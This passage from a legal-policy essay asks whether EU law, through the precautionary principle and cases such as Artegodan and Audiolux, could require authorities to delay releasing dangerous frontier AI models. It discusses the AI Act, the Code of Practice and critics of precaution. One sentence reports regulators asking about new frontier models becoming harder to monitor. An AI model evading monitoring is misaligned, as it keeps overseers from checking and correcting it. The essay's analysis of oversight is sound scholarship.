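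| Date | What applies from then | Effect on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | Only if somebody uses the model for a banned practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | The developer must comply, but the Commission cannot yet fine it |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement | The Commission can investigate, request measures and impose fines |
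| 2 December 2026 | The bans that the Omnibus added | Only for the banned practices |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Indirect, through systems that other companies build on the model |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Indirect, as above |

So in December 2026 everything that matters most for a frontier model is in force, including Article 93.

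The revision supports the argument that lawmakers have settled the matter, because they returned to the Act two years after adopting it and still did not introduce approval for models. They also presented the revision as deregulation, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, quotes the official talk of "simplification" and "burden reduction". A judge who added a heavy new duty soon afterwards would be moving in the opposite direction. However, Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. The lawmakers delayed a good deal, but they also added to the list of bans and kept the aim of a high level of protection.

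The Commission has started to use its new powers cautiously. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

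Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to have the Commission go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The Commission is not known to have used Article 93 to take a model off the market, and limited capacity may be part of the reason. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect.

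### What companies promise in the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little guidance on how a company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A voluntary code fills much of that gap. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed this chapter would concern about 5 to 15 companies.

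In recital 7 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess completely from the available data. The Commission's Communication of 2000 allowed recourse to precaution in a similar situation. Recital 3 of the chapter adds that assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. The text cited here is the copy on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

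The recital concludes from precaution only that companies should take account of current trends in AI development and adoption when they identify systemic risks. A company should therefore consider what its models may soon be able to do, as well as what it has already observed. The recital does not say that uncertainty is a reason to hold a model back.

The commitments further on are much stronger, although they do not mention precaution by name. Before release, the company must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how these tiers keep the risk acceptable. It then applies a safety margin, which must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users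 get around.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with the development, release or use of a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, signatories must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary", before going on. They must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

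Suppose a developer has defined a tier for models that give a novice substantial help making a known pathogen. Its new model scores just below that tier, but the testers had only a week and suspect they missed some of the model's abilities. A company without a safety margin could release the model. A signatory has to take the doubt into account, and may have to treat the model as if it had reached the tier. It could then limit access to vetted users, which the chapter lists among its examples of safety mitigations, and test again. This commitment is precautionary in substance, and it reaches further than Article 93 because it covers development and internal use as well as the market.

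The weak point is that the company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable, whereas in *Artegodan* a public authority chose the level of protection, within legal limits. The company justifies its choice in a document called a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. It must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The office can question the explanation, but the company does not have to wait for a favourable answer.

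The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that did not sign must still comply with Article 55 but has to demonstrate compliance in another way. Even for signatories, the code has limited legal force. The European Parliament's researchers point out that only harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a company complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

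On content, the code is still a far better starting point for a precautionary duty than the treaty's environmental clause. It was written for frontier models, names the precautionary principle, and describes the act in dispute, which is holding a model back. A claimant who relies on it does not have to explain why a clause about pollution should apply to software.

The code is much worse as a source of law. A general principle of EU law needs a basis in the treaties or in the legal traditions of the member states, and promises by a couple of dozen companies are neither. Those promises also bind developers, whereas *Artegodan* concerned the duties of public authorities.

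The code is more useful as a guide to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission would therefore struggle to argue that the duty to mitigate systemic risks never requires a company to delay a release. A court could reach the same view by reading "mitigate" in light of the precautionary principle, and it could cite the code as evidence that leading developers consider a rule that sometimes requires delay workable. This statutory duty on companies would be narrower than a general duty but easier to defend.

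The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the practices that Article 5 bans, also non-binding, come closer to the reasoning in *Artegodan*. Gulotta draws attention to point 93, where the Commission combines the Act's aim of a high level of protection with Article 191(2), the environmental clause. It concludes that authorities should take a "comprehensive approach" to deciding whether a harm is significant, considering indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones. The Court of First Instance reasoned in much the same way in *Artegodan*. However, the guidelines use this reasoning only to interpret one term in the bans on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and they do not address withholding a model.

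| Text | Legal force | Reference to precaution | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 191(2) of the treaty | Binding, highest rank | Express, for environmental policy | EU institutions |
| AI Act, Articles 55 and 93 | Binding | None in these articles | Developers; the Commission "may" intervene |
| Guidelines on banned practices | Not binding | Express, through Article 191(2) | Authorities that apply the bans |
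| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Express, in a recital | Companies that signed |

### Constitutional values or scientific precaution

Vargas and De Gregorio give a deeper reason for leaving the Act alone. They argue that the EU's digital legislation has developed a different approach to risk from that of food or chemicals law. They call this approach constitutional because it measures risk by the effect on fundamental rights and democracy, and treats proportionality and accountability as guiding principles.

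Digital law leaves most risk assessment to companies, deals with harms that are hard to measure, and seldom ends in a ban. Companies instead report, adjust their products and reassess the risk, and precaution becomes "one option among many".

If this is right, a court that imported the law on medicines into the AI Act would combine two systems that work differently. An AI regulator depends on the developer for most of its information, which in Vargas and De Gregorio's view leaves it in a "structurally reactive position".

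Vargas and De Gregorio's account is convincing for EU law on personal data and online platforms, but less complete for frontier models. They focus mainly on assessments of fundamental rights and say little about Articles 55 and 93, which also protect public health and safety. The safety chapter calls for measurable tiers of capability and estimates of probability and severity. This looks more like older, scientific risk regulation, although the company still sets the limits.

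Their thesis also describes how lawmakers and regulators have acted, which doesn't mean a court must approve. Vargas and De Gregorio themselves see serious drawbacks, since people may suffer significant interference with their rights before enforcement begins, and private companies have wide discretion. Constitutional values don't necessarily favour restraint either. They include the right to life, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies.

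Gulotta starts from the same concern for rights and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. She thinks precaution is the most effective way to protect fundamental rights where the science does not permit a full evaluation of a risk. In her view, authorities could use it to stop the deployment of some systems. Her example is deepfake technology on platforms that children use, since nobody yet knows the psychological effects. She accepts that this could slow innovation. She also thinks the Act relies too heavily on companies to assess themselves, without credible public oversight.

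Gulotta writes that, in practice, precaution may leave no option but to refrain from using a technology until it is scientifically certain that people can use it safely. *Artegodan* does not support this strictest version of her proposal, because its test is reasonable doubt. Her reading of the case law is better supported. She notes that purely hypothetical risks do not count and that the necessary degree of uncertainty may vary with the value at stake.

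Her argument also gives limited help to anyone who wants a judge to impose a duty. She doubts that the courts could provide effective protection after the event, and addresses her proposals mainly to the Commission, national authorities and companies. She wants the Commission to use its existing enforcement powers and set common benchmarks for national authorities. These proposals are compatible with the view that lawmakers have already chosen the scheme, provided that those who run it apply it more cautiously.

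### When the Commission's power might become a duty

A claimant could avoid most of the objections to a general duty by accepting the Act as it stands and arguing only that, in a clear case, the Commission must use the power it already has under Article 93. No court is known to have considered this argument, so it relies entirely on extending existing case law.

The argument would begin with *France v Commission*, in which the General Court tied the requirement to take precautions to the exercise of powers conferred by legislation. Article 93 of the AI Act confers such a power. The judge would be applying the lawmakers' scheme instead of replacing it, and the claimant would not be asking for a new kind of authority or a system of approval.

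The main obstacle for a claimant is that Article 93 says the Commission "may" request measures, whereas the statute in *Artegodan* said "shall". The claimant has to argue that precaution should turn "may" into "must", which goes further than the court did in 2002. The words "where necessary and appropriate" help a little, because it is odd to find a measure both necessary and appropriate and then decline to take it. German administrative law has a doctrine for such situations, under which an authority's discretion can shrink to zero when only one lawful choice remains.

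The Commission would have a duty to remove the model only if milder measures would not work. It can talk to the company first, ask for better safeguards, or accept commitments from the company and make them binding. If any of these would work, proportionality favours it over removal.

Suppose the AI Office has evaluated a model and found that it gives an untrained person working instructions for a dangerous pathogen. Independent laboratories have confirmed the result. The developer intends to publish the weights next week, has no safeguard that would survive publication, and refuses to wait. If the Commission did nothing and gave no good reason, a court could plausibly hold that it had misused its discretion. If the developer kept the same model on its own servers and let only vetted researchers use it, the case against the Commission would be much weaker. If experts disagreed about the test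 results, the Commission could probably satisfy any duty by examining them properly.

Even in the clear case, the court would need a standard for how much risk is too much, and the Act does not set one. The most practical candidate is the limit in the developer's own safety framework, at least if the AI Office has reviewed the framework and treated it as sufficient for Article 55. The Commission would then have trouble explaining why a model above that limit could stay on the market.

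A duty of this kind could also discourage evaluations. If it arises only after an evaluation has revealed a serious risk, the Commission can avoid it by not evaluating the model, and its small staff would often give it an honest excuse. Article 90 of the Act partly remedies this by allowing a panel of independent scientists to alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. But the Commission "may" respond to such an alert, and does not have to. A claimant would therefore have to rely on the precautionary principle twice, first to make the Commission investigate and then to make it act on what it finds. A duty to investigate is easier to defend, because the Commission could still decide, once it has the evidence, that the model can stay on the market.

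## The argument that precaution is a poor guide to AI policy

Even if judges could lawfully impose a duty to delay dangerous AI models, doing so might be unwise. Several critics of the precautionary principle think it leads to bad decisions whoever applies it, so its legal status matters little to them.

Debates about precaution often conflate two objections. The logical objection is that every choice carries some risk, so a rule against taking uncertain risks forbids every choice. The empirical objection is that delaying useful products does more harm than it prevents. Only the empirical objection depends on how useful or dangerous AI models turn out to be.

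### Risks on both sides

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the logical objection to a strong version of the principle. Under this version, governments must regulate any risk to health, safety or the environment that is even barely plausible scientifically, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high.

Sunstein objects that this rule "leads in no direction at all". Long testing protects patients from bad new drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Banning nuclear power may lead to more coal being burned. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency feared that strict limits on arsenic in drinking water would drive people to private wells, which contained even more arsenic.

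Suppose a model helps laboratories find new drugs but may also help attackers make a pathogen. An authority can allow its release today or order a six-month delay. The strong version forbids the release because the model might help an attacker, but it also forbids the delay because patients might die waiting for a drug. Every other option breaks the rule too, including restricting the model to vetted laboratories, since the vetting might let in an attacker or keep out a useful laboratory.

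A moderate version avoids the contradiction. Once the authority has reasonable grounds to think the danger is real, it may order the delay without waiting for proof, or it may decide to accept the risk. However, this version gives the authority little help in choosing between the two.

Under a precautionary duty that weighs the harm from delay, the authority has to compare that harm with the risk of release. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-month delay would lead to 100 deaths because treatments arrive later, and that the model has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 50,000 people. Release would then cause 500 deaths on average, so a delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a fifth of that risk. If the developer does not improve its safeguards during the six months, the delay may only postpone the attack, and the 100 patients would die for no benefit. If the chance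 of an attack is only 0.1 per cent, release would cause 50 deaths on average, and the authority should allow it.

Defenders of strong precaution can escape Sunstein's contradiction by applying the rule only to developers. It is then clear what the rule requires, because a developer that cannot prove its model safe must keep it off the market. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a burden-shifting rule of this kind, partly because it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products.

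This reply is logically sound, but the rule gives an answer only because it leaves out the patients who would have benefited. Sunstein thinks people tolerate the omission because they weigh losses more heavily than missed gains of the same size. A death from a released model is a visible loss, whereas nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived six months earlier.

The word "specific" in *Artegodan* removes some of these conflicts. If the authority must act only against specific potential risks, a general fear that AI will end humanity does not trigger the rule, and in fairness neither should a general hope that it will cure cancer. The authority would then compare only dangers and benefits that somebody can describe. It would still face a hard choice when both are specific, as in the example.

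The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection. He argues that the precautionary principle conflicts with well-established requirements of rational choice, so it can guide what people believe but cannot be used to choose an action. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* questions this argument. Even if Peterson is right, much of *Artegodan* still holds, because the court used precaution mainly to decide how much proof an authority needed.

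### Worst cases and probabilities

Majone (2002) argues in *What Price Safety?* that precaution makes authorities focus on the worst outcome and neglect how likely it is. He compares this approach to the minimax rule in decision theory, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose one option causes ten deaths if a feared event happens and none if it does not, while a second option causes one death either way. Minimax selects the second option however unlikely the event is. Someone minimising expected deaths would choose it only if the event's probability were above one in ten. Majone then reduces the ten deaths to 1.1. Minimax still selects the second option, although the event would now have to be more than about 90 per cent likely to justify that choice.

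This is a good argument against ignoring probabilities, but it doesn't justify releasing the model. If a delay would lead to 100 deaths and an attack would kill 50,000 people, a delay that removed the danger would be worthwhile once the chance of an attack passed 0.2 per cent. Applying Majone's own method can therefore lead to strict precautions against unlikely events.

But it needs a probability, and there may be no credible one for a new AI model. Majone doubts that this is a special problem, because he thinks anyone who is completely ignorant has to treat all the possible outcomes as equally likely. For the model, that would mean a 50 per cent chance of an attack, or 67 per cent if one lists small and large attacks separately, and no sensible regulator would rely on either figure. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein argues instead that people sometimes cannot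 assign probabilities, and that this may be true of some problems raised by AI.

Majone also accepts a limited role for precaution when irreversible damage is imminent, or when the possible loss is unbounded, so that nobody can calculate an expected value. Human extinction is the obvious candidate for an unbounded loss. But somebody could reply that delay might also lead to extinction, for instance because a better model would have helped to stop a pandemic. Both choices would then risk an unbounded loss, and Sunstein's problem would return. The exception for imminent damage is more useful. It fits a developer that is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model much better than it fits a worry about some later system.

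His other main point is that money and staff spent on poorly understood risks are not available for well-known ones. His example is a strict EU limit on aflatoxins, which are carcinogens found in peanuts and other crops. World Bank economists estimated that the limit would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64 per cent, or about $700 million a year, compared with exports under the international standard. It would prevent less than one death a year in the EU.

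An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. If the Commission's small evaluation unit had to clear every frontier model of every conceivable danger, it would have less time for a model that had just done badly in a test. Majone also objects that the Commission's Communication counts only the overall cost "to the Community", which leaves out the African farmers. A European order could likewise delay a model that clinics elsewhere wanted to use, and a fair comparison would include their patients.

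### The innovation principle and the cost of delay

Castro and McLaughlin apply such objections to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF argues that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits" and wants governments to follow an innovation principle instead of the precautionary principle. Governments would generally encourage innovations, on the grounds that most are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks. They would regulate only if the possible harm is more than minor and markets, liability law and existing rules will not deal with it.

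According to OECD's *The PP and innovation*, the European Risk Forum, an industry group, proposed the innovation principle in 2013 in an open letter to the presidents of the EU institutions. The Commission has since used it as a tool for making legislation friendlier to innovation. But unlike precaution, the innovation principle has "no legal anchoring", so a developer could not invoke it against *Artegodan* in court as a principle of equal rank, and would do better to rely on proportionality.

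ITIF concedes that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". This concession narrows the disagreement a good deal, because the same reasoning would allow precaution against a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe.

ITIF denies that AI could do so, but its evidence is weak. It quotes the head of a robotics company, who thinks a scientist is as likely to build Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, as to accidentally build the space station from Lego. That may address the fear of a machine uprising as people imagined it in 2019, but not the fear that a person will use a model to make a weapon. Many of ITIF's examples of excessive caution also involve technologies such as delivery robots on pavements or Google's street photography. A government can easily correct the problems these cause, so it is sensible to wait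 for them to appear.

The empirical claim is stronger against long or general bans. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared nearly 40,000 patient visits with and without an assistant built on one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly. A rule that kept every such model off the market until somebody proved it safe would have prevented this improvement.

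If the next model were held back for six months, the clinics could go on using the old one, so the study does not measure what would be lost. That loss is whatever the new model would have added in that time, which may be large or trivial. A company that defends a release by listing everything AI has done for medicine is counting benefits that the delay would not take away.

Medical research is harder to assess because its results reach patients late. Also in 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design new antibiotics. They made 24 of the compounds, found that seven acted selectively against bacteria, and showed that two worked in mice. The result is impressive, but the researchers used specialised systems, which a duty limited to frontier AI would not have covered, and the compounds have not yet cured a patient. If a general-purpose model speeds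 up work of this kind, delaying it does real harm, though much of that harm is still a forecast.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, criticizes the tools of precaution. It argues that the kind of risk management used for medicines is ill-suited to large language models, and proposes regulating specific applications case by case. That is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, where the regulator can examine the actual use. It works less well if the danger comes from the model itself, because a regulator is unlikely to be able to review what an attacker does with a copy of the weights.

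The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, illustrates the harm a total ban can do by imagining a modern regulator who has to approve the first steam engine. Knowing about global warming, the regulator might well refuse, and so prevent the enormous rise in living standards that followed industrialisation. The OECD suggests pilot projects and regular reviews instead of a single decision to ban or allow. This suits a technology whose effects build up over decades and which a government can restrict later, but a government cannot recall an AI model's weights once they are published.

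### Replies from EU law and from Sunstein

Much of this criticism does not apply to the EU's version of precaution. The Commission's Communication requires authorities to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and Sunstein calls the document "generally quite sensible". In paragraph 195 of *Artegodan*, the court counted the loss of treatment options as a reason against withdrawing a medicine. A duty to withhold models would therefore be a poor extension of *Artegodan* if it took no account of lost benefits.

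Sunstein objects to the Communication giving health priority over economic considerations. He argues that a tiny improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage people's health. But this priority would not decide the case of the model with medical uses, since lives are at stake whether the model is released or delayed. It would matter more if a delay only reduced the developer's sales.

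Majone is less satisfied with the Communication. He notes that its cost-benefit test includes public acceptability, and he suspects that a test this elastic could justify any measure. The wording does leave room for that, but in *Artegodan* the court read the medicines committee's opinions closely, which suggests that judges can give such a test some force.

Sunstein (2006) later defended stronger precautions against some dangers. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He also supports special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible.

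A six-month delay before a developer publishes a model's weights can be an option of this kind. The authority gives up the benefits of release for that period but can still stop the release if further tests go badly. The option is worth much less if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because the authority could still have it withdrawn after release. The delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die whom an earlier release would have saved. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only if the harm from release would be much greater than the harm from delay, or if the delay is likely to produce useful information.

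Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls planning for the worst case "a terrible idea" for most regulation, because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he finds it attractive under some conditions, for instance if the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. A Lawfare article goes further and treats AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach.

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) argues that mild versions of the two principles are compatible. In Kaivanto's model, a regulator compares the expected losses from blocking a harmless product with those from allowing a harmful one. The regulator blocks the product if wrongly allowing it would be far worse, allows it if wrongly blocking it would be far worse, and otherwise waits and monitors.

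The model shows that a regulator can take both precaution and innovation seriously without contradicting itself. But to use it, the regulator must estimate how much harm each mistake would do, and Kaivanto accepts that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose AI model. A regulator might still be able to make a narrower comparison, such as weighing the harm from delaying one AI model against the danger that it would help someone make a pathogen.

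These criticisms rule out a blanket duty to withhold every frontier model until its developer proves it safe. Such a duty either contradicts itself or ignores the people harmed by delay, and it would occupy scarce staff with models that nobody has good reason to fear. A duty to delay a particular model is much easier to defend if there is solid evidence of a grave danger and the delay is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. The logical objection does not apply to that duty, because the authority has to weigh the risks of both releasing and delaying the model. The empirical objection could still defeat it in a given case if the lost benefits turned out to be larger than the harm avoided.

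## When a court may draw a general principle from a narrower text

If no statute imposes a duty to delay a dangerous AI model, a judge would have to derive it from a general principle, and might have to find that principle in texts written about something else. The Court of First Instance found a general principle of precaution this way in *Artegodan*. Seven years later, in the company-law case *Audiolux*, minority shareholders asked the Court of Justice to use much the same reasoning to recognise a general principle protecting them, but it refused.

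### What the minority shareholders of RTL wanted

Audiolux held a small stake in RTL Group, a Luxembourg broadcaster. In the first half of 2001, the Belgian company Groupe Bruxelles Lambert gave the German media company Bertelsmann its 30 per cent stake in RTL in exchange for 25 per cent of Bertelsmann. Audiolux and other minority shareholders wanted to sell on the same terms, and sued in Luxembourg to annul the deal or, failing that, to obtain damages.

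The Luxembourg courts found nothing in national law to support Audiolux's claim, and the EU's Takeover Directive of 2004 came too late to help. The directive requires whoever gains control of a listed company to offer to buy out the other shareholders at a fair price, but member states had until May 2006 to apply it. Audiolux therefore argued that EU law already contained a principle of equal treatment of shareholders, which the directive merely spelled out. It cited older directives that mention equal treatment and a code of conduct that the Commission had recommended in 1977.

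The French and Polish governments agreed that some such principle existed, although Poland thought it too general for a court to apply directly. Ireland and the Commission denied that it was a general principle of EU law.

Advocate General Trstenjak (2009), who sided with Ireland and the Commission in *Audiolux u.a.*, writes that judges can develop a general principle from the spirit and system of the treaties or draw it from the legal orders of the member states. When they draw on the member states, they compare the legal orders critically and don't look for the lowest common denominator. In either case the principle has to express a basic value of the legal order, which is why it ranks with the treaties. Examples include proportionality and the right to an effective remedy in court.

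Trstenjak accepted that the equality of shareholders recurs throughout European company law. But no member state had given it constitutional rank, and it had no role outside company law. The provisions that Audiolux cited dealt with particular situations, and under the 1977 code, which was not binding, it was only "desirable" for all shareholders to have the chance to sell on equal terms.

The Court of Justice reached the same result on 15 October 2009. *The Court of Justice in 2009*, a review of the year by the court's president, Skouris, summarises the reasoning. The existence of some provisions protecting minority shareholders does not establish a general principle, particularly if those provisions confer only limited and well-defined rights. EU law recognises a broad principle of equal treatment, but one cannot deduce from it that a dominant shareholder must make the others an offer,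 when that duty would arise, or which of several possible protections they should have. Those are legislative choices that require weighing the interests involved and fixing precise rules in advance.

### The recognition test

The court did not set out a checklist, but its reasons and the advocate general's amount to a test. A proposed general principle should meet three conditions:

- It has a general and comprehensive scope, so it applies beyond one field of law and beyond the situations that existing rules already cover.
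- It has constitutional rank, because it expresses a basic value of the treaties or of the member states' legal orders.
- It does not contain detailed choices that belong to the legislature.

*General Principles of EU Law and Private Law* (2018), a textbook chapter, describes general principles as "deeply rooted principles without which a civilised society would not exist". Some recognised principles are more technical than the phrase suggests, but this high standard helps explain why judges rarely recognise new ones.

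Under these conditions, anyone who asks a court for a new principle in order to win a particular case is likely to face a dilemma. According to Trstenjak, most scholars considered the equality of shareholders too vague to apply until legislators or judges gave it more definite content. But a version precise enough to give Audiolux its buy-out would have been too precise to count as "general".

The Court of Justice repeated the distinction two weeks later in a tax case, *NCC Construction Danmark A/S v Skatteministeriet* (2009). A Danish builder wanted to deduct all the value added tax on its general costs, although some of its sales were exempt from the tax. It relied on the principle of fiscal neutrality, which lawmakers intended to reflect equal treatment in matters of value added tax. The court held that equal treatment has constitutional status, but that fiscal neutrality needs legislation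 to give it effect, and that legislation may limit it through detailed rules. So a rule can derive from a general principle without sharing its rank, and the same could be true of a rule about AI derived from precaution.

The judges were open to general principles in some cases. In *ČEZ*, decided between those two judgments, Austrian landowners had sued to stop a nuisance from the Temelín nuclear power plant in the Czech Republic. Austrian law gave weight to a plant's official authorisation only if Austrian authorities had issued it. Skouris reports that the court held the ban on discrimination by nationality to be a general principle that also applies under the separate treaty on atomic energy. The judges could extend the principle from one treaty to another because they only had to ask whether Austria treated Czech installations worse than its own, and did not have to design anything to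 apply it.

*ČEZ* also suggests that a general concern for safety may not be enough. Austria could not justify the discrimination by the need to protect life and health, because Community legislation, which included the Czech authorisation, already ensured that protection. A court might likewise regard the AI Act as already protecting people from dangerous models. The comparison is imperfect because frontier models, unlike the Temelín plant, are released without approval from any authority.

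### *Artegodan* beside *Audiolux*

*Audiolux* did not overrule *Artegodan*, and the two cases differ in several ways that favour the earlier one.

| Point of comparison | *Artegodan* (2002) | *Audiolux* (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Treaty articles, one of which makes precaution binding in environmental policy | Provisions in several directives, and a non-binding code |
| Content | "Appropriate measures" against specific potential risks | An offer to buy shares on the terms of an earlier sale |
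| Scope | Health, safety and the environment, in all the Community's activities | Company law |
| Who has the duty | Public authorities | A dominant shareholder |
| Purpose in the dispute | To help interpret a statutory duty | To create a duty that no statute yet imposed |

The treaty source helps a claimant because a principle drawn from the treaties already has a claim to constitutional rank, whereas ordinary legislation usually records a choice that lawmakers can reverse. But the treaty states precaution only for the environment, and *Audiolux* does not decide how far judges may extend such a clause. A claimant can argue that *Audiolux* rejected only an inference from secondary legislation, though an opponent can reply that the court's concern about legislative choices applies whatever the source.

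National constitutions add a little support. France's Charter for the Environment, which has had constitutional force since 2005, requires public authorities to adopt provisional and proportionate measures against uncertain damage that could be serious and irreversible. This is a precautionary duty, but it too concerns the environment.

The principle in *Artegodan* easily passes the test on content. The phrase "appropriate measures" lets the authority choose among a warning, a restriction and a ban, so the court did not have to choose. This openness helps precaution qualify as a general principle, but it also makes precaution a poor basis for ordering one specific measure.

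Trstenjak reasoned that if EU law had already contained a sufficiently precise duty to treat shareholders equally, lawmakers would not have needed to harmonise the subject. The same argument would have troubled the court in *Artegodan*, because ministers at Nice had suggested that the treaty's health provisions might need to mention precaution.

The argument is weaker against a broad principle than against a precise rule. Lawmakers often write down a principle that judges have already recognised, as they did with proportionality and many fundamental rights, and nobody concludes that the principle did not exist before. But it is hard to see why lawmakers would spend years negotiating the price and timing of takeover offers if a court could have deduced them from the principle of equality.

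Who would bear the duty also mattered. Trstenjak noted that fundamental rights, including equality, primarily protect individuals against public authority, and she doubted that judges could transfer them directly to private law. Audiolux cited *Mangold* (2005), in which the Court of Justice applied a general principle against age discrimination in a dispute between an employee and a private employer. Trstenjak had found no principle to apply, so she saw no need to discuss *Mangold*. That case shows that a general principle can sometimes affect private parties, but *Artegodan* does not establish a precautionary duty for them, because the court spoke only of public authorities.

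The difference in purpose may matter most for AI. In *Artegodan* the general principle only had to influence how authorities applied an existing duty, whereas in *Audiolux* it would have had to create the duty. A claimant who wants to stop a model that no authority is obliged to stop is closer to Audiolux's position.

### "Authorities must guard against serious uncertain risks from AI"

No court is known to have applied the *Audiolux* test to AI, so the argument that follows extends the test to a new area. The first candidate for a general principle is a broad duty on public authorities to guard against serious but uncertain risks from AI.

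The words "from AI" are a problem because a principle that covers a single technology is no more general than one that covers a single branch of company law. The claimant does better to leave them out and argue that the principle in *Artegodan* already covers the danger. The court then has to decide only whether a model that could help somebody make a pathogen poses a specific potential risk to public health, and whether an EU authority is responsible for dealing with it, without having to recognise a new principle.

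That version has a good chance of meeting the test because it covers several policy fields, is based on treaty articles, and leaves the choice of measure to the authority. A claimant can also cite Article 35, the health provision of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal value as the treaties since December 2009.

Without the words "from AI", the principle covers only health, safety and the environment. It would cover an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen, and probably a model that disabled a hospital's computers. It would not obviously cover biased recruitment software or political manipulation, though both can be serious. Gulotta's proposal to apply precaution to fundamental rights in general would therefore need a step that the court did not take in *Artegodan*.

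The bigger difficulty is that winning this argument might achieve little, because an authority can guard against a risk in many ways milder than a delay.

Trstenjak adds two cautions that apply here. The first is that judges have less need of general principles in a densely regulated field, because those principles serve partly to fill gaps. The AI Act has made AI a much more densely regulated field than it was. The second caution is that the court may not take the legislature's place when the legislature can fill the gap itself. Taken literally, this goes rather far, because the legislature can fill almost any gap in ordinary EU law. It is more convincing as a warning about gaps that have several reasonable solutions.

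### "Frontier models must not be released until proved safe"

The second candidate would give the claimant a definite result, but it fails the test.

To apply the duty, a court would first have to decide which models count as frontier models. The AI Act has a threshold based on training computation, but judges could not deduce that figure, or any other, from the precautionary principle. They would have to decide whether "release" includes giving a few outside testers access. They would need a standard of safety, a list of acceptable tests and an authority to judge the results. They would also have to decide what happens to models already on the market.

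The law on medicines answers such questions because legislators wrote the answers into it. It specifies trials, an approving authority and a system of renewal. The Takeover Directive likewise lets each member state set the percentage of votes that amounts to control, and defines a fair price as the highest price the bidder paid over a period of six to twelve months before the offer. Audiolux was in effect asking judges to supply a scheme of this kind, and a claimant who relied on the second candidate would be asking for the same.

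The court held in *Audiolux* that the principle of equal treatment cannot determine which of several means should protect minority shareholders. The precautionary principle likewise does not determine whether a society should control dangerous models through prior authorisation, compulsory testing, strict liability or close supervision after release. The EU legislature has already chosen a mixture of testing and supervision. A judge who required prior authorisation instead would override that choice, and the treaty's precaution clause does not mention approval before sale.

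Legal certainty is a further obstacle. Trstenjak worried that a newly recognised principle would have no clear starting date and might in practice apply the directive to deals made before it came into force. Similarly, a developer that released a model last year could have followed every article of the AI Act and still have broken an unwritten rule.

The EU could still adopt the second candidate as legislation. Corbisier (2011) points out that the outcome for minority shareholders would be different once Luxembourg had implemented the Takeover Directive. The principle the shareholders argued for was acceptable as law, but legislators had to enact it.

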